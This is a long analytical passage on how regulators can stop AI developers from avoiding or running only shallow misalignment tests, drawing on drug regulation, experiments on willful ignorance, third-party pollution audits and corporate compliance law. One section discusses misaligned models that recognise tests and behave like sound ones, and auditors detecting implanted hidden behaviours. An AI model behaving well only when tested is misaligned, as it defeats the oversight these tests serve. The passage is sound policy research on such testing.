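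A company that reports all its results honestly can still mislead a regulator by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose the regulator begins 90% confident that a product is sound and will approve it at 95%, where the expected benefit of approval equals the expected harm. If research were free and instantaneous, the company could continue until the regulator's confidence either reached 95% or fell to zero. The product would be approved about 94.7% of the time. Since 5% of approved products would be bad, nearly half of all bad products would get through. On average, the regulator would do no better than if it had rejected everything.

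The regulator does better if it can influence how much research the company does. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements and match them to stages in the history of US drug regulation.

In the company-controlled arrangement, the company chooses when to apply and applies only once, and the regulator must approve or reject the product on the evidence so far. In the early twentieth century, drug makers could in effect sell a drug whenever they liked and leave doctors and patients to judge it. Then a toxic medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed about 106 people, and a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data before marketing. The FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more data. A regulator with that power tends to ask for a lot because the company pays for the research. Expecting this, the company gives up sooner on products with poor early results, including some good ones.

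After the thalidomide disaster, the 1962 amendments moved the FDA towards fixing its standards before research began. In the model, a regulator that can commit to a standard in advance chooses a more lenient one than it would be tempted to demand later, so that the company has a reason to continue its research. Both sides are better off than if the regulator kept asking for more.

If research is free and delay costs nothing, a regulator that commits to a standard gets every decision right, whereas a company in control gets too many bad products approved. As research or delay becomes more expensive, a strict regulator can keep so many good products off the market that society does better with the company in control. For misalignment, the direct cost of testing is probably small compared with the release value, which favours a regulator that commits. But a few months' delay may be very expensive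 for a developer racing its rivals, and this counts as a loss to society in Henry and Ottaviani's model, which includes the company's profits in social welfare.

Company control in this model is still stricter than a rule-in standard, because the regulator can refuse. The model corresponds to a rule-in standard when the regulator is confident enough to approve the product at the outset. The company then applies immediately and does no research. So a company that needs approval produces evidence only if the regulator starts out unconvinced.

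The assumption that everyone sees the research is strong. Henry and Ottaviani note that the company could instead observe the results privately and disclose them verifiably, but only if the regulator knows how long the research lasted. A developer that runs five tests and reports only the best one violates this condition, as do drug companies that have biased the published record of their trials by reporting selectively.

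### Useless products that are worth testing

A drug company might pay for a trial of a drug it knows to be useless if approval is profitable enough. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial that costs $10 million. An effective drug passes 80% of the time, and a useless one passes 5% of the time, by luck. If approval brings $100 million, a company with a useless drug earns $5 million on average, so it can expect to lose $5 million after paying for the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, it can expect to make $40 million from the same trial. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one and companies run trials of them all, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

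The regulator can remove the temptation by making the test harder to pass by luck. The chance of a lucky pass must be no greater than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. For the $1 billion drug, that means 1% instead of 5%.

Bates and colleagues apply this reasoning to simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that trials cost $50 million. The table shows what a company would gain on average by submitting a placebo.

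| Simplified rule | Chance that a placebo wins approval | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two trials succeed | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial succeeds at a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | about $0 | +$450 million |
| At least one of two trials succeeds | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

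The loosest of these rules is unusual, but the FDA did approve the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

AI developers differ from the company in this example because they usually don't know whether their model is misaligned. They may want to release it either way, and the tests cost them little compared with what a release brings in. With the figures from the worked example, the cost of the test alone would deter a developer from submitting a misaligned model only if such a model passed less than about once in 120 attempts. A large application fee could deter developers as an expensive trial does, but it would also deter those with sound models and modest revenues.

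Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, take up that objection by letting firms choose how large a trial to run as well as whether to apply. A firm whose product is worse than the existing alternatives runs the smallest trial allowed, because its best hope is a lucky result, which is less likely with a larger sample. This is shallow testing under a rule-out standard, and it suggests that the regulator should at least set a minimum trial size.

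Hossain and colleagues also calculate a critical level of strictness, at which a firm whose product is only as good as the alternatives would break even by applying. A stricter standard would drive away some good products without keeping out any more bad ones, since the makers of bad products have already stopped applying. The regulator should therefore never be stricter than this, and may want to be more lenient. Using rough public figures, they find that the usual 5% threshold suits drugs with about the median revenue. For a cancer drug expected to earn around $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%.

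A lenient threshold set for ordinary drugs would make it profitable to gamble on an ineffective drug with much larger potential sales. Hossain and colleagues reply that this is unlikely in practice, because the market and continued monitoring would generally expose an ineffective drug before it became a blockbuster. That argument is weaker for AI, because a misaligned model can be very useful to its customers. Poor sales may not expose it, and it could cause serious harm before anyone noticed.

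Bates and colleagues propose a more flexible remedy than a single pass mark, based on e-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a score that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the product is useless. The regulator lets the company earn at most the cost of the trial multiplied by the score, so a company with a useless product can't expect to make a profit. Good products tend to score higher and earn more. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who doesn't know how many useless products exist protects itself best against the worst case by using contracts that make useless products unprofitable, since otherwise their makers could swamp the regulator with them.

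In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (October 2026), Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas extended this to evidence that builds up over time. A firm that watches its results as they arrive can stop when they happen to look good, so a contract designed for one fixed trial may no longer deter it from testing a useless product. Chugg and colleagues show how to design contracts that make a useless product unprofitable on average no matter when the firm stops. The contracts use a running score, and a useless product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, and so on.

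For instance, a regulator could charge a $10 million entry fee, allow sales worth $100 million once the score reaches 20, and another $500 million once it reaches 100. A useless product would earn at most $5 million on average from each stage, or $10 million in total, which only covers the fee. A staged AI release could work similarly, with limited access at first and wider access as evidence accumulates. The scheme would also make repeated testing unprofitable, provided that every result counted toward the running score.

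### Misaligned models that test like sound ones

All of this relies on someone knowing how a bad product behaves in the test. In a drug trial they do, because a useless drug should perform like a placebo, and random assignment of patients lets them calculate how often a placebo will pass by luck. Misalignment has no equivalent of a placebo, because misaligned models could differ in countless ways and some may recognise the test.

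A misaligned model that performs like a sound one in testing causes more trouble for an e-value contract than a high error rate would. Suppose that both models produce the same test results with the same probabilities. Payment depends only on the results, so their developers earn the same on average. Any contract that prevents the misaligned model's developer from profiting therefore also prevents the sound model's developer from profiting. Running more trials or setting a stricter threshold doesn't help. The regulator can only admit both models or neither, unless it finds other evidence that separates them, perhaps from their internal workings or training.

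The falling penalty proposed by Poggi and Strulovici would fail in a different way, because a misaligned model that behaves well when tested would lower the measured risk just as a safe one does. Its developer could collect apparently strong evidence of safety, launch the model, and face a reduced penalty after an accident. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the regulator would grow more confident with every good result and approve the release, though neither the regulator nor the company would have learned anything about the danger.

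In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can always discover the exact risk if it pays enough. If no test could reveal the risk, every firm would remain ignorant, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure would have the same effect. Developers would have no findings to avoid, but their models would be no safer. Current misalignment tests seem to fall between these extremes, since auditors find some hidden behaviours and miss others. Incentives matter for the behaviours that a developer could find by looking harder, but finding the rest requires better tests.

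None of these economists model that kind of invention, and the incentives for it may be worse. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that each firm sells a different product, partly to avoid a free-rider problem. If all firms sold the same product, each would benefit from what the others spent on learning about the product's risks, and would be less willing to spend anything itself. AI models differ from one another, but a method for detecting misalignment in one company's model could often work on its rivals' models too. A developer that invented one would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Under a rule-in standard, it would also make it easier for others to find a reason to block its own release.

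## Experiments on chosen ignorance and on auditors paid by the firm they audit

Economic models predict what firms would do if they followed their incentives, but it takes experiments to test whether people really turn down free information because it would oblige them to act. Researchers have mostly studied this with a simple laboratory game played for a few dollars. A field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer to the worry about rule-out standards by testing what happens to inspection reports when the firm no longer picks and pays its own inspector.

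### A free button that many people don't press

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, paired strangers and let one member of each pair decide how much money both would get. In the baseline version, the chooser saw all the payoffs. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the partner $1, while option B gave them $5 each. Most choosers (74%) picked B, giving up $1 so that their partner would get $4 more.

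In another version, the choosers still knew that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but they didn't know what their partner would get. The partner's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both people.

| Option | Chooser gets | Partner gets if interests conflict | Partner gets if interests coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
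| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The chooser could click a button to find out, for free, which game it was, and could then pick either option, but 44% of choosers didn't click. Among choosers whose interests conflicted with their partner's, the share who chose the fair option fell from 74% in the baseline version to 37%. In that group, everyone who had stayed ignorant took the $6, while 75% of those who had clicked chose fairly. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people in the baseline version had been fair mainly because they disliked *appearing* unfair, to themselves or to others.

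The choosers who stayed ignorant had quite a good excuse. Without the information, the partner's expected payoff is $3 whichever option the chooser picks, so A looks no worse for the partner than B. The harm comes from not clicking to reveal the information. Someone who clicks and then does whatever is best for the partner earns $5.50 on average, and the partner always gets $5. Someone who takes A without clicking earns 50 cents more, and the partner gets $2 less on average.

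Choosers could still take the $6 after clicking and learning that their partner would lose out, whereas a finding of danger under a rule-in standard blocks the release. By Good's Theorem, then, looking should not have left anyone worse off, unless the knowledge itself made the $6 less pleasant to take. To imitate a rule-in standard, the game would have to force choosers to take B whenever they clicked and found a conflict. Clicking would then cost a purely selfish person 50 cents on average, and even the 26% who openly took the $6 in the baseline version would have a reason not to click. In this respect, the game probably understates the temptation to stay ignorant under a rule-in standard.

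Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that people might have skipped the button because clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, or because doing nothing can feel less blameworthy than doing something. They replaced the button with two folders, one of which revealed the partner's payoffs, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. They also made the choices anonymous, so that even they couldn't tell who had chosen what. Still, 53% of choosers opened the folder that hid the payoffs, and fair choices fell from 78% to 22% when interests conflicted. Only 54 students took part, half of them as choosers, so these percentages are rough.

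The effect is smaller when results from many experiments are pooled. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in variations of this experiment. In these experiments, 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, two of the researchers described this as a fall from 55% to 39%.

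The share of people who choose ignorance varies widely around the average. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) looked at 14 studies that used the original game and found that the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. Some other studies, including some with Norwegian participants, found no effect. Small design changes can have large effects. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when they would see the information unless they declined it. People also avoid information less when it is cheaper to get, and more when they are short of time.

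If employees at an AI company respond similarly, it could matter whether a misalignment test runs by default or only when someone requests it. We can't tell from the laboratory results how much it would matter, but changing the default takes very little effort.

### Excuses, indifference and inattention

Some people who don't press the button may prefer not to know about the conflict because they would then feel obliged to be fair. Only these people, who want an excuse, are practising strategic ignorance. Thoroughly selfish people, who will take the $6 regardless, have no use for the information and may not bother to get it. Others may not be paying attention.

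To separate these motives, Vu and colleagues compared people who chose to get the information with people who received it automatically. Those who chose it were seven percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice, whereas the two groups should have been equally altruistic if ignorance were just a matter of chance. The researchers concluded that people stay ignorant at least partly to protect their self-image, though they could not rule out that some had unintentionally failed to click for the information.

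The seven-point gap is weaker evidence of excuse-seeking than it may seem. If selfish people don't click because they don't care, the people who do click will be fairer than average even if nobody is looking for an excuse. This indifference can't explain why altruistic choices became less common overall, since the selfish people would have taken the larger payment anyway. But if some other people were inattentive and would have been fair if told about the conflict, the mixture could produce both results.

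Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran a more direct test as part of a set of studies with 4,626 participants. In a control version of the game, they kept the options, the information and the way to get it the same, but the chooser's payment went to a third person. Choosers therefore had no selfish act to excuse, yet many still avoided the information. Exley and Kessler estimated that concern about one's image explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original game. If 40 people out of 100 avoid the information, that is at most about 8 to 14 of them. The others may have been lazy, inattentive or confused, or may have disliked bad news or having to weigh one person's interests against another's.

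Many people in these games turned down information that was free, instant and accurate, apparently without needing an excuse. So a developer's refusal of such a test is not, by itself, good evidence that it is avoiding an answer it fears. But most of Exley and Kessler's participants were choosing between payments of 50 and 60 cents. Inattention is a much less plausible explanation when a company declines a test that could stop a release worth $100 million.

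Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that some people who avoid information would care about it if they saw it. Epperson and Gerster, in *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, found that willful ignorance about farming practices increased consumption of meat from intensive farms, both in a laboratory experiment and at university canteens. The people who preferred to avoid free evidence responded particularly strongly when they saw it, so they were not indifferent, but their response disappeared within two weeks. A company that acted on unwelcome findings only while they were recent would need a rule that made the findings binding, and that rule would give it more reason to avoid them.

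Chosen ignorance doesn't always change the outcome, though. *Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers* (Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 1,370 people in a game where one player proposes how to divide some money and, if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often give up money to reject unfair offers, so learning that an offer is unfair can cost them. Among people who could choose whether to find out, 53% chose not to. They rejected only 6% of offers, while those who looked rejected 39% of unfair offers. But the overall rejection rate among people given the choice was 21%, which was not significantly different from the rate among people the researchers told directly.

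Offer and colleagues interpret this as sorting, in which people who would punish unfairness look for it and others don't. A developer might likewise skip a test because it would release the model whatever the result. In that case, skipping the test deprives outsiders of information, but requiring it could change the release decision only if someone else could act on the finding.

### Whether ignorance protects people from punishment

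Nobody could penalise choosers in the original game, so they mostly needed an excuse for themselves. Under a rule-in standard, an outside authority acts on what it learns. *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2014) came closer to this by adding a third person who saw the decision and the payoffs and could punish the chooser. When the outcome was unfair, choosers who had stayed ignorant received less punishment than those who had looked and then done the same thing. Ignorant choosers received more punishment than informed ones when the outcome was not unfair.

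So the punishers disapproved of staying ignorant, but less than of knowingly causing harm. If regulators or juries reason the same way, a developer that released a misaligned model would face a smaller penalty if it hadn't looked for misalignment than if it had known. The experiment supports the direction of the gap assumed in the worked example, but not any particular size.

Research on blame gives a similar ranking. According to Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance*, people blame those who chose ignorance less than those who knew, but more than those who were ignorant by accident. They suggest several reasons. Observers may infer that someone who declined to look already suspected the answer, or didn't care about the people affected. Observers may also infer that the person would have gone ahead anyway. In one experiment, participants read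 about a chief executive who launched a harmful product without knowing about the harm. They thought the executive was more likely to have launched it even with full knowledge if the ignorance was deliberate. (Some courts go further and treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge, under the doctrine of willful blindness.)

People assign less blame for chosen ignorance if the information would have been expensive to get. A developer can therefore defend itself by pointing to the cost of a thorough audit, though this defence should weaken as audits become cheaper. Observers can assign this blame only if they know that someone chose not to look. A shallow test may therefore protect a developer better than no test, since an outsider who can't judge the test's sensitivity may take it for an honest attempt to find the problem.

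Rules can also discourage people from looking when they have nothing to hide. In *Norms as obligations*, Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) ran an online version of the game in which some participants received an instruction about which option to choose. The instruction served some participants' own interests and required a sacrifice from others. Participants tended to follow both kinds of instruction, and both made them less likely to look up free information about how their choice would affect the other person. Hoeft and colleagues argue that people treat an authoritative rule as having settled the matter, so further information seems unnecessary.

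Staff working under a rule-in standard might similarly treat "no danger demonstrated" as settling the question. However, the experiment's instructions covered only which option to take. If a rule required people to investigate, the same obedience would lead them to do so.

### Why a company may behave differently

The people in these games decided alone, for small sums, and usually had no further dealings with the person they affected. A company has lawyers who can explain which discoveries would create a duty to act, so it may avoid those discoveries far more deliberately than the participants did. It also divides responsibility, so one employee can cut the testing budget, another can run the remaining tests, and a third can approve the release because those tests found no danger, without any of them feeling that they personally chose to remain ignorant.

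Repeated dealings probably work in the opposite direction. A developer expects to sell more models to the same customers, who may discover the misalignment for themselves, and its own safety staff may object or resign. The games leave out these pressures, so the 40% of players who avoided information can't tell us how often companies would avoid tests. The games do show that a substantial minority of people will decline free information about harm to others, that some of them do so because they want an excuse, and that bystanders partly accept the excuse.

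### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Instead of remaining ignorant, a company can order a test and influence the tester. In Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that found this system "largely corrupted". Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

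The experiment covered 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, describes it as the first randomised controlled trial of an environmental regulation. The researchers assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
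2. Auditors received their fee from a central pool instead of from the plant. The fee was fixed in advance, at a level that covered the cost of taking the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reporting.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and were far less likely to falsely describe a plant as compliant. The plants also reduced their emissions, presumably because a plant that could no longer count on a false pass had more reason to cut its pollution.

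Because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random, the reform is the most likely cause of both improvements. But the researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the comparison with the old system can't show which of them mattered. Random assignment of auditors might not have worked without the repeat measurements, for example, and a government that adopted only the central pool might not get the same results.

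The old system resembles a rule-out standard in which the company picks its own examiner. The plants wanted readings below the limit, and the auditors supplied them. This supports the worry that a company that needs a clean result will tend to get one. The reform suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on making the company want the truth, since the plants still had the same basic interest in a favourable report but no longer controlled who wrote it.

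Outside evaluators who depend on AI developers for work may face similar pressure, but copying the Gujarat reform would be difficult. Its repeat measurements relied on an agreed way to measure a pollutant, so a second reading much higher than the first gave the regulator reason to suspect the first auditor. There is no agreed way to measure misalignment, and in *AuditBench* an AI agent's success at finding hidden behaviours depended heavily on which tools it had. If a second auditor finds misalignment where the first found none, the first may have been dishonest, unlucky or less well equipped, and a regulator would struggle to decide who had earned a bonus for accuracy.

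As a partial substitute, the regulator could give auditors some models with deliberately implanted faults, without telling them which ones, and pay them according to how many of the faults they found. Because the regulator would know which models were faulty, it could spot auditors who passed everything. However, an auditor might be good at finding implanted faults and poor at finding the kinds of misalignment that arise by accident. An auditor who could tell which models had implanted faults might also work hard only on those, because they determined the bonus.

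## Corporate compliance law: when looking for violations raises a company's liability

A company that investigates its employees for crimes risks prosecution, because what it finds can become evidence against it. US law generally makes a company liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even if it explicitly told them not to. Legal scholars have debated since the 1990s whether this rule leads companies to monitor their employees more closely or gives them a reason not to.

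### How monitoring can raise a company's fines

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that monitoring deters some employees from committing crimes, which reduces the fines a company can expect, but also makes the government more likely to discover the crimes that still happen, which increases them. Prosecutors can subpoena the company's records, and companies have no right against self-incrimination.

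*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates the problem with a firm where five employees each commit a crime if nobody monitors them. The government detects each crime with a probability of 1 in 5, so the firm can expect one fine. If the firm monitors its staff, only three commit crimes, but the probability of detection rises to 1 in 2, so the firm can expect 1.5 fines and must also pay for the monitoring. Larger fines don't help, because 1.5 large fines still cost more than one. In general, monitoring raises expected fines if it multiplies the probability of detection by more than it divides the number of crimes. In this example, it multiplies the probability of detection by 2.5 and divides the number of crimes by about 1.7.

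Even when monitoring reduces a company's fines, the company may do too little of it. Suppose monitoring cuts the number of offenders from five to two and raises the detection rate from 1 in 5 to 1 in 3. The expected number of fines then falls from one to two-thirds. At the higher detection rate, the fine must be three times the harm from one crime for the average penalty per crime to equal that harm. Monitoring therefore saves the company an amount equal to the harm from one crime, although it prevents three. A fine of nine times the harm would correct this, but it would also make the company overspend on other precautions and produce too little.

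Companies also struggle to make a threat of monitoring believable. If the employees in the first example believed the threat, only three would offend, and the company could save money by not monitoring, because it would expect 0.6 fines instead of 1.5. Employees who can't see whether anyone reviews their phone calls may realize this and ignore the threat.

Some precautions, such as strict controls on cash or bonuses based on long-run profits, can prevent crimes without making the remaining ones easier to detect, so large fines do encourage companies to adopt these precautions. Similarly, an AI developer that fears finding misalignment may still spend heavily on training its model to behave well, but it has less reason to check whether the training worked.

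For that developer, the chance to repair a fault before release takes the place of deterrence as the main benefit of looking.

### Lower fines and duties to monitor

Arlen and Kraakman compare several ways to restore the incentive to monitor. The table shows simple versions of them applied to the first example, where F is the ordinary fine.

| Rule | Expected fines without monitoring | Expected fines with monitoring |
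|---|---|---|
| The fine is the same either way | F | 1.5F |
| Prosecutors can't use the company's findings against it | F | 0.6F |
| The company pays 40% of the fine if it monitors | F | 0.6F |
| The company pays nothing if it monitors adequately | F | 0 |

Barring prosecutors from using the company's findings would work only if companies trusted prosecutors to ignore them, which Arlen and Kraakman thought implausible. The fine would also have to rise to five times the harm, because prosecutors would still have only a 1 in 5 chance of proving a crime without the company's help. Some companies couldn't pay that much. Reducing the fine for companies that monitor gives them the same incentive without requiring prosecutors to ignore evidence. In 1997, Arlen and Kraakman knew of no legal system that set fines to exactly offset the increased chance of detection.

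A company that owes nothing once it has monitored adequately has the strongest reason to monitor. Its threats to investigate and report its staff also become believable, because it has to carry them out to escape liability. But it no longer pays for the crimes that remain, so it may expand a line of business that attracts crime. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour high fines that are reduced, but still substantial, for a company that monitors its staff, investigates suspicions and reports what it finds.

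The federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, in force since 1991, roughly follow this structure, although Arlen and Kraakman considered the guidelines' incentives inadequate. Prosecutors also reward companies that report themselves and cooperate. Arlen (2022) credits this mixture of broad liability and rewards with helping the US reach more criminal settlements with large companies than any other country. But we can't infer from the number of settlements how many crimes companies chose not to look for.

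The rewards may be too small to persuade some companies. In White & Case's *2025 Global Compliance Risk Benchmarking Survey* (2025), about half of the respondents whose organisations had decided not to report themselves to the US Justice Department said that the potential costs might outweigh the benefits, and about half mentioned the length and cost of the resulting investigation. But larger rewards also have a drawback. Admati (2026), in *Profitable Misconduct*, finds that discounts for self-reporting or compliance programmes can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable.

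Krawiec (2005), in *Organizational Misconduct*, objects that courts can't tell an effective compliance programme from a cosmetic one, so companies have a reason to buy cheap programmes that reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. Krawiec cites several large studies in which companies with more of the usual compliance structures also had more misconduct. Companies with more misconduct have more reason to adopt these structures, so the studies don't show that the programmes were useless. Still, the objection would also apply to rewards for misalignment testing if the regulator couldn't judge how reliably the tests detect misalignment. Krawiec would keep liability strict and reward a company only after its programme had produced information that led to those responsible being punished.

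Discounts on fines would also do little for an AI developer whose main loss from finding a problem is the release itself, as in the worked example. To offset that loss, the regulator would have to offer something like a faster route back to release once the developer fixes the problem.

### Willful blindness

Another approach, the doctrine of willful blindness, removes the benefit of not knowing by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the US Supreme Court said the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it.

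The case concerned Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer that bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then asked an American patent attorney whether it could sell its version in the US, but didn't mention that it had copied SEB's. The attorney didn't find SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion. The Supreme Court held that a jury could reasonably conclude that Pentalpha had been willfully blind to the patent.

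Pentalpha commissioned a check and was still held liable, so a company can't always protect itself by running a test that it has set up to miss the problem. A developer might be in a similar position if it strongly suspected its model of deceiving users and hid the grounds for that suspicion from the outside testers it hired.

But a developer that simply runs few tests can usually escape the willful blindness doctrine. In the worked example, the developer thought there was a 10% chance of misalignment, which is not a high probability. Running few tests can also keep that estimate low, because the developer never sees the results that would raise it. Nor is limited testing necessarily a deliberate action to avoid the truth, since it can have innocent causes. The Supreme Court intended these limits. It rejected the lower court's looser standard of deliberate indifference to a known risk, and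 said that willful blindness must go beyond recklessness and negligence.

The doctrine is therefore most useful against a developer that gets alarming early results and then cancels the follow-up tests. Using it this way could make the first tests seem riskier to run. The doctrine also matters only where liability depends on knowledge, as in a fraud case over false assurances to customers. Product-safety law sometimes goes further and imputes knowledge, treating a company as knowing whatever reasonable care would have revealed.

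### Directors' duty to stay informed

Company directors can also be personally liable for failing to stay informed. The leading cases come from Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies. In *In re Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims over matters such as improper payments to doctors. The judge approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting important information to them, including on legal compliance. Only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or set one up and consciously fail to oversee it.

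For years, courts usually dismissed such claims. Then *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, tests had repeatedly found listeria in the company's plants and managers knew about it, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. The directors pointed out that the company had to meet government food-safety rules and that managers discussed general operations with the board. The court held that this wasn't enough, because food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream and the board therefore had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it.

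This duty addresses cases where staff know about a danger and the board doesn't. If a court considered misalignment equally central to an AI company's business, directors who had never arranged to hear about it could be liable. Directors who ignored clear warnings could also be liable. But the duty does not specify how sensitive the tests must be. A board that regularly received null results from shallow tests, and had no reason to doubt them, would probably have met the duty.

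*Short Changing Compliance* argues that the growing use of stock to pay directors undermines their incentive to monitor compliance. Managers paid in stock prefer not to reveal how much the company spends on compliance, because heavy spending can suggest a high risk of misconduct. An AI company might similarly worry that investors would take a large budget for misalignment tests as a sign that it distrusted its models.

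### Environmental self-audits

Environmental law provides the most evidence on what companies do when they can report their own violations in exchange for a smaller penalty. Many companies can't tell whether they comply with pollution rules without a systematic search, called a self-audit. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at its Texas facilities.

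Companies feared that regulators and litigants would use audit results against them. An audit leaves documents that opponents can demand in court, and employees who know about a problem may have to testify or may report it to the regulator. These fears grew when regulators penalised some companies, including the brewer Coors in Colorado, for emissions problems that the companies had reported themselves and that regulators might never have found.

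In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded with its Audit Policy, which it revised in 2000. Environmental fines have a punitive part and a part that recovers what the company gained by breaking the rules. The EPA waives the punitive part if the company meets nine conditions. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) sets them out. The company must discover the violation through an audit or a similar systematic programme, not through monitoring that the law already requires. It must report the violation within 21 days and before the EPA announces an inspection, and normally correct it within 60 days. It must also repair any harm, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the EPA. The policy excludes recent repeat violations and those that caused serious harm or an imminent danger. A company that found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions gets a 75%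 reduction in the punitive part.

The company still has to pay back what it gained, so it can't profit by breaking the rules on purpose and then confessing. But the policy offers nothing for violations that have already done serious harm, or for those found through required tests. If a similar policy covered misalignment, a law requiring developers to run a test would remove the reward for reporting what that test found.

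The EPA's policy is only guidance on how officials use their discretion, so companies wanted the firmer protection of a statute. By August 2001, 26 states had passed laws protecting self-audits, beginning with Oregon in 1993. Five gave companies a privilege, which lets them withhold audit documents from opponents and keep them out of evidence. Rhode Island gave them immunity from penalties for violations they reported and corrected, and the other 20 provided both.

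### What companies disclosed

The EPA cited the number of disclosures as evidence of the policy's success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. To find out how serious the violations were, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 completed cases under the policy, covering about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 ordinary enforcement cases from the same years, 1994 to 1999.

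Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations, but 17.0% of those in ordinary cases. The average fine per violation, before any discount, was $5,674 under the policy, compared with $17,800 in ordinary cases the EPA handled itself and $527,236 in those that went to court. The telephone company GTE accounted for 600 of the self-disclosed violations, and 511 of these were failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

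The structure of the discount may explain much of this. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that the EPA will find a violation without its help. Reporting then saves money only if the punitive part is more than 90% of the fine, however large the fine is. Neglecting paperwork saves a company little, so nearly all of the fine is punitive. In GTE's case, the punitive part was about 98%, so GTE would have gained by reporting even if it put the chance of detection at only 3%. Failing to install pollution-control equipment can save a company a great deal, which it would still owe after reporting.

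Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest other explanations. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find, and confessing to illegal emissions is more likely to lead to private lawsuits. Some companies may also have confessed to small violations to draw attention away from larger ones. The data don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show that the audits were shallow, because a company could have found a serious leak, repaired it and told nobody.

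Stafford used data on hazardous-waste facilities to examine whether disclosing violations brings other benefits. Facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected later, and those with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. Frequently inspected facilities were also more likely to disclose. A company might therefore be able to use disclosure strategically to avoid future inspections.

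Studies disagree about whether enforcement leads companies to report their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if they had recently experienced inspections or other enforcement. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence of this in a comparison of 551 companies that disclosed violations between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that did not use the policy. But every company in the comparison group had been caught breaking environmental law during the same period, so these companies had probably received more attention from regulators than the average company. That would make an effect of enforcement harder to detect. Short and Toffel's result therefore seems more informative, and it suggests that rewards for disclosure work better when companies think the regulator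 might find the violation anyway.

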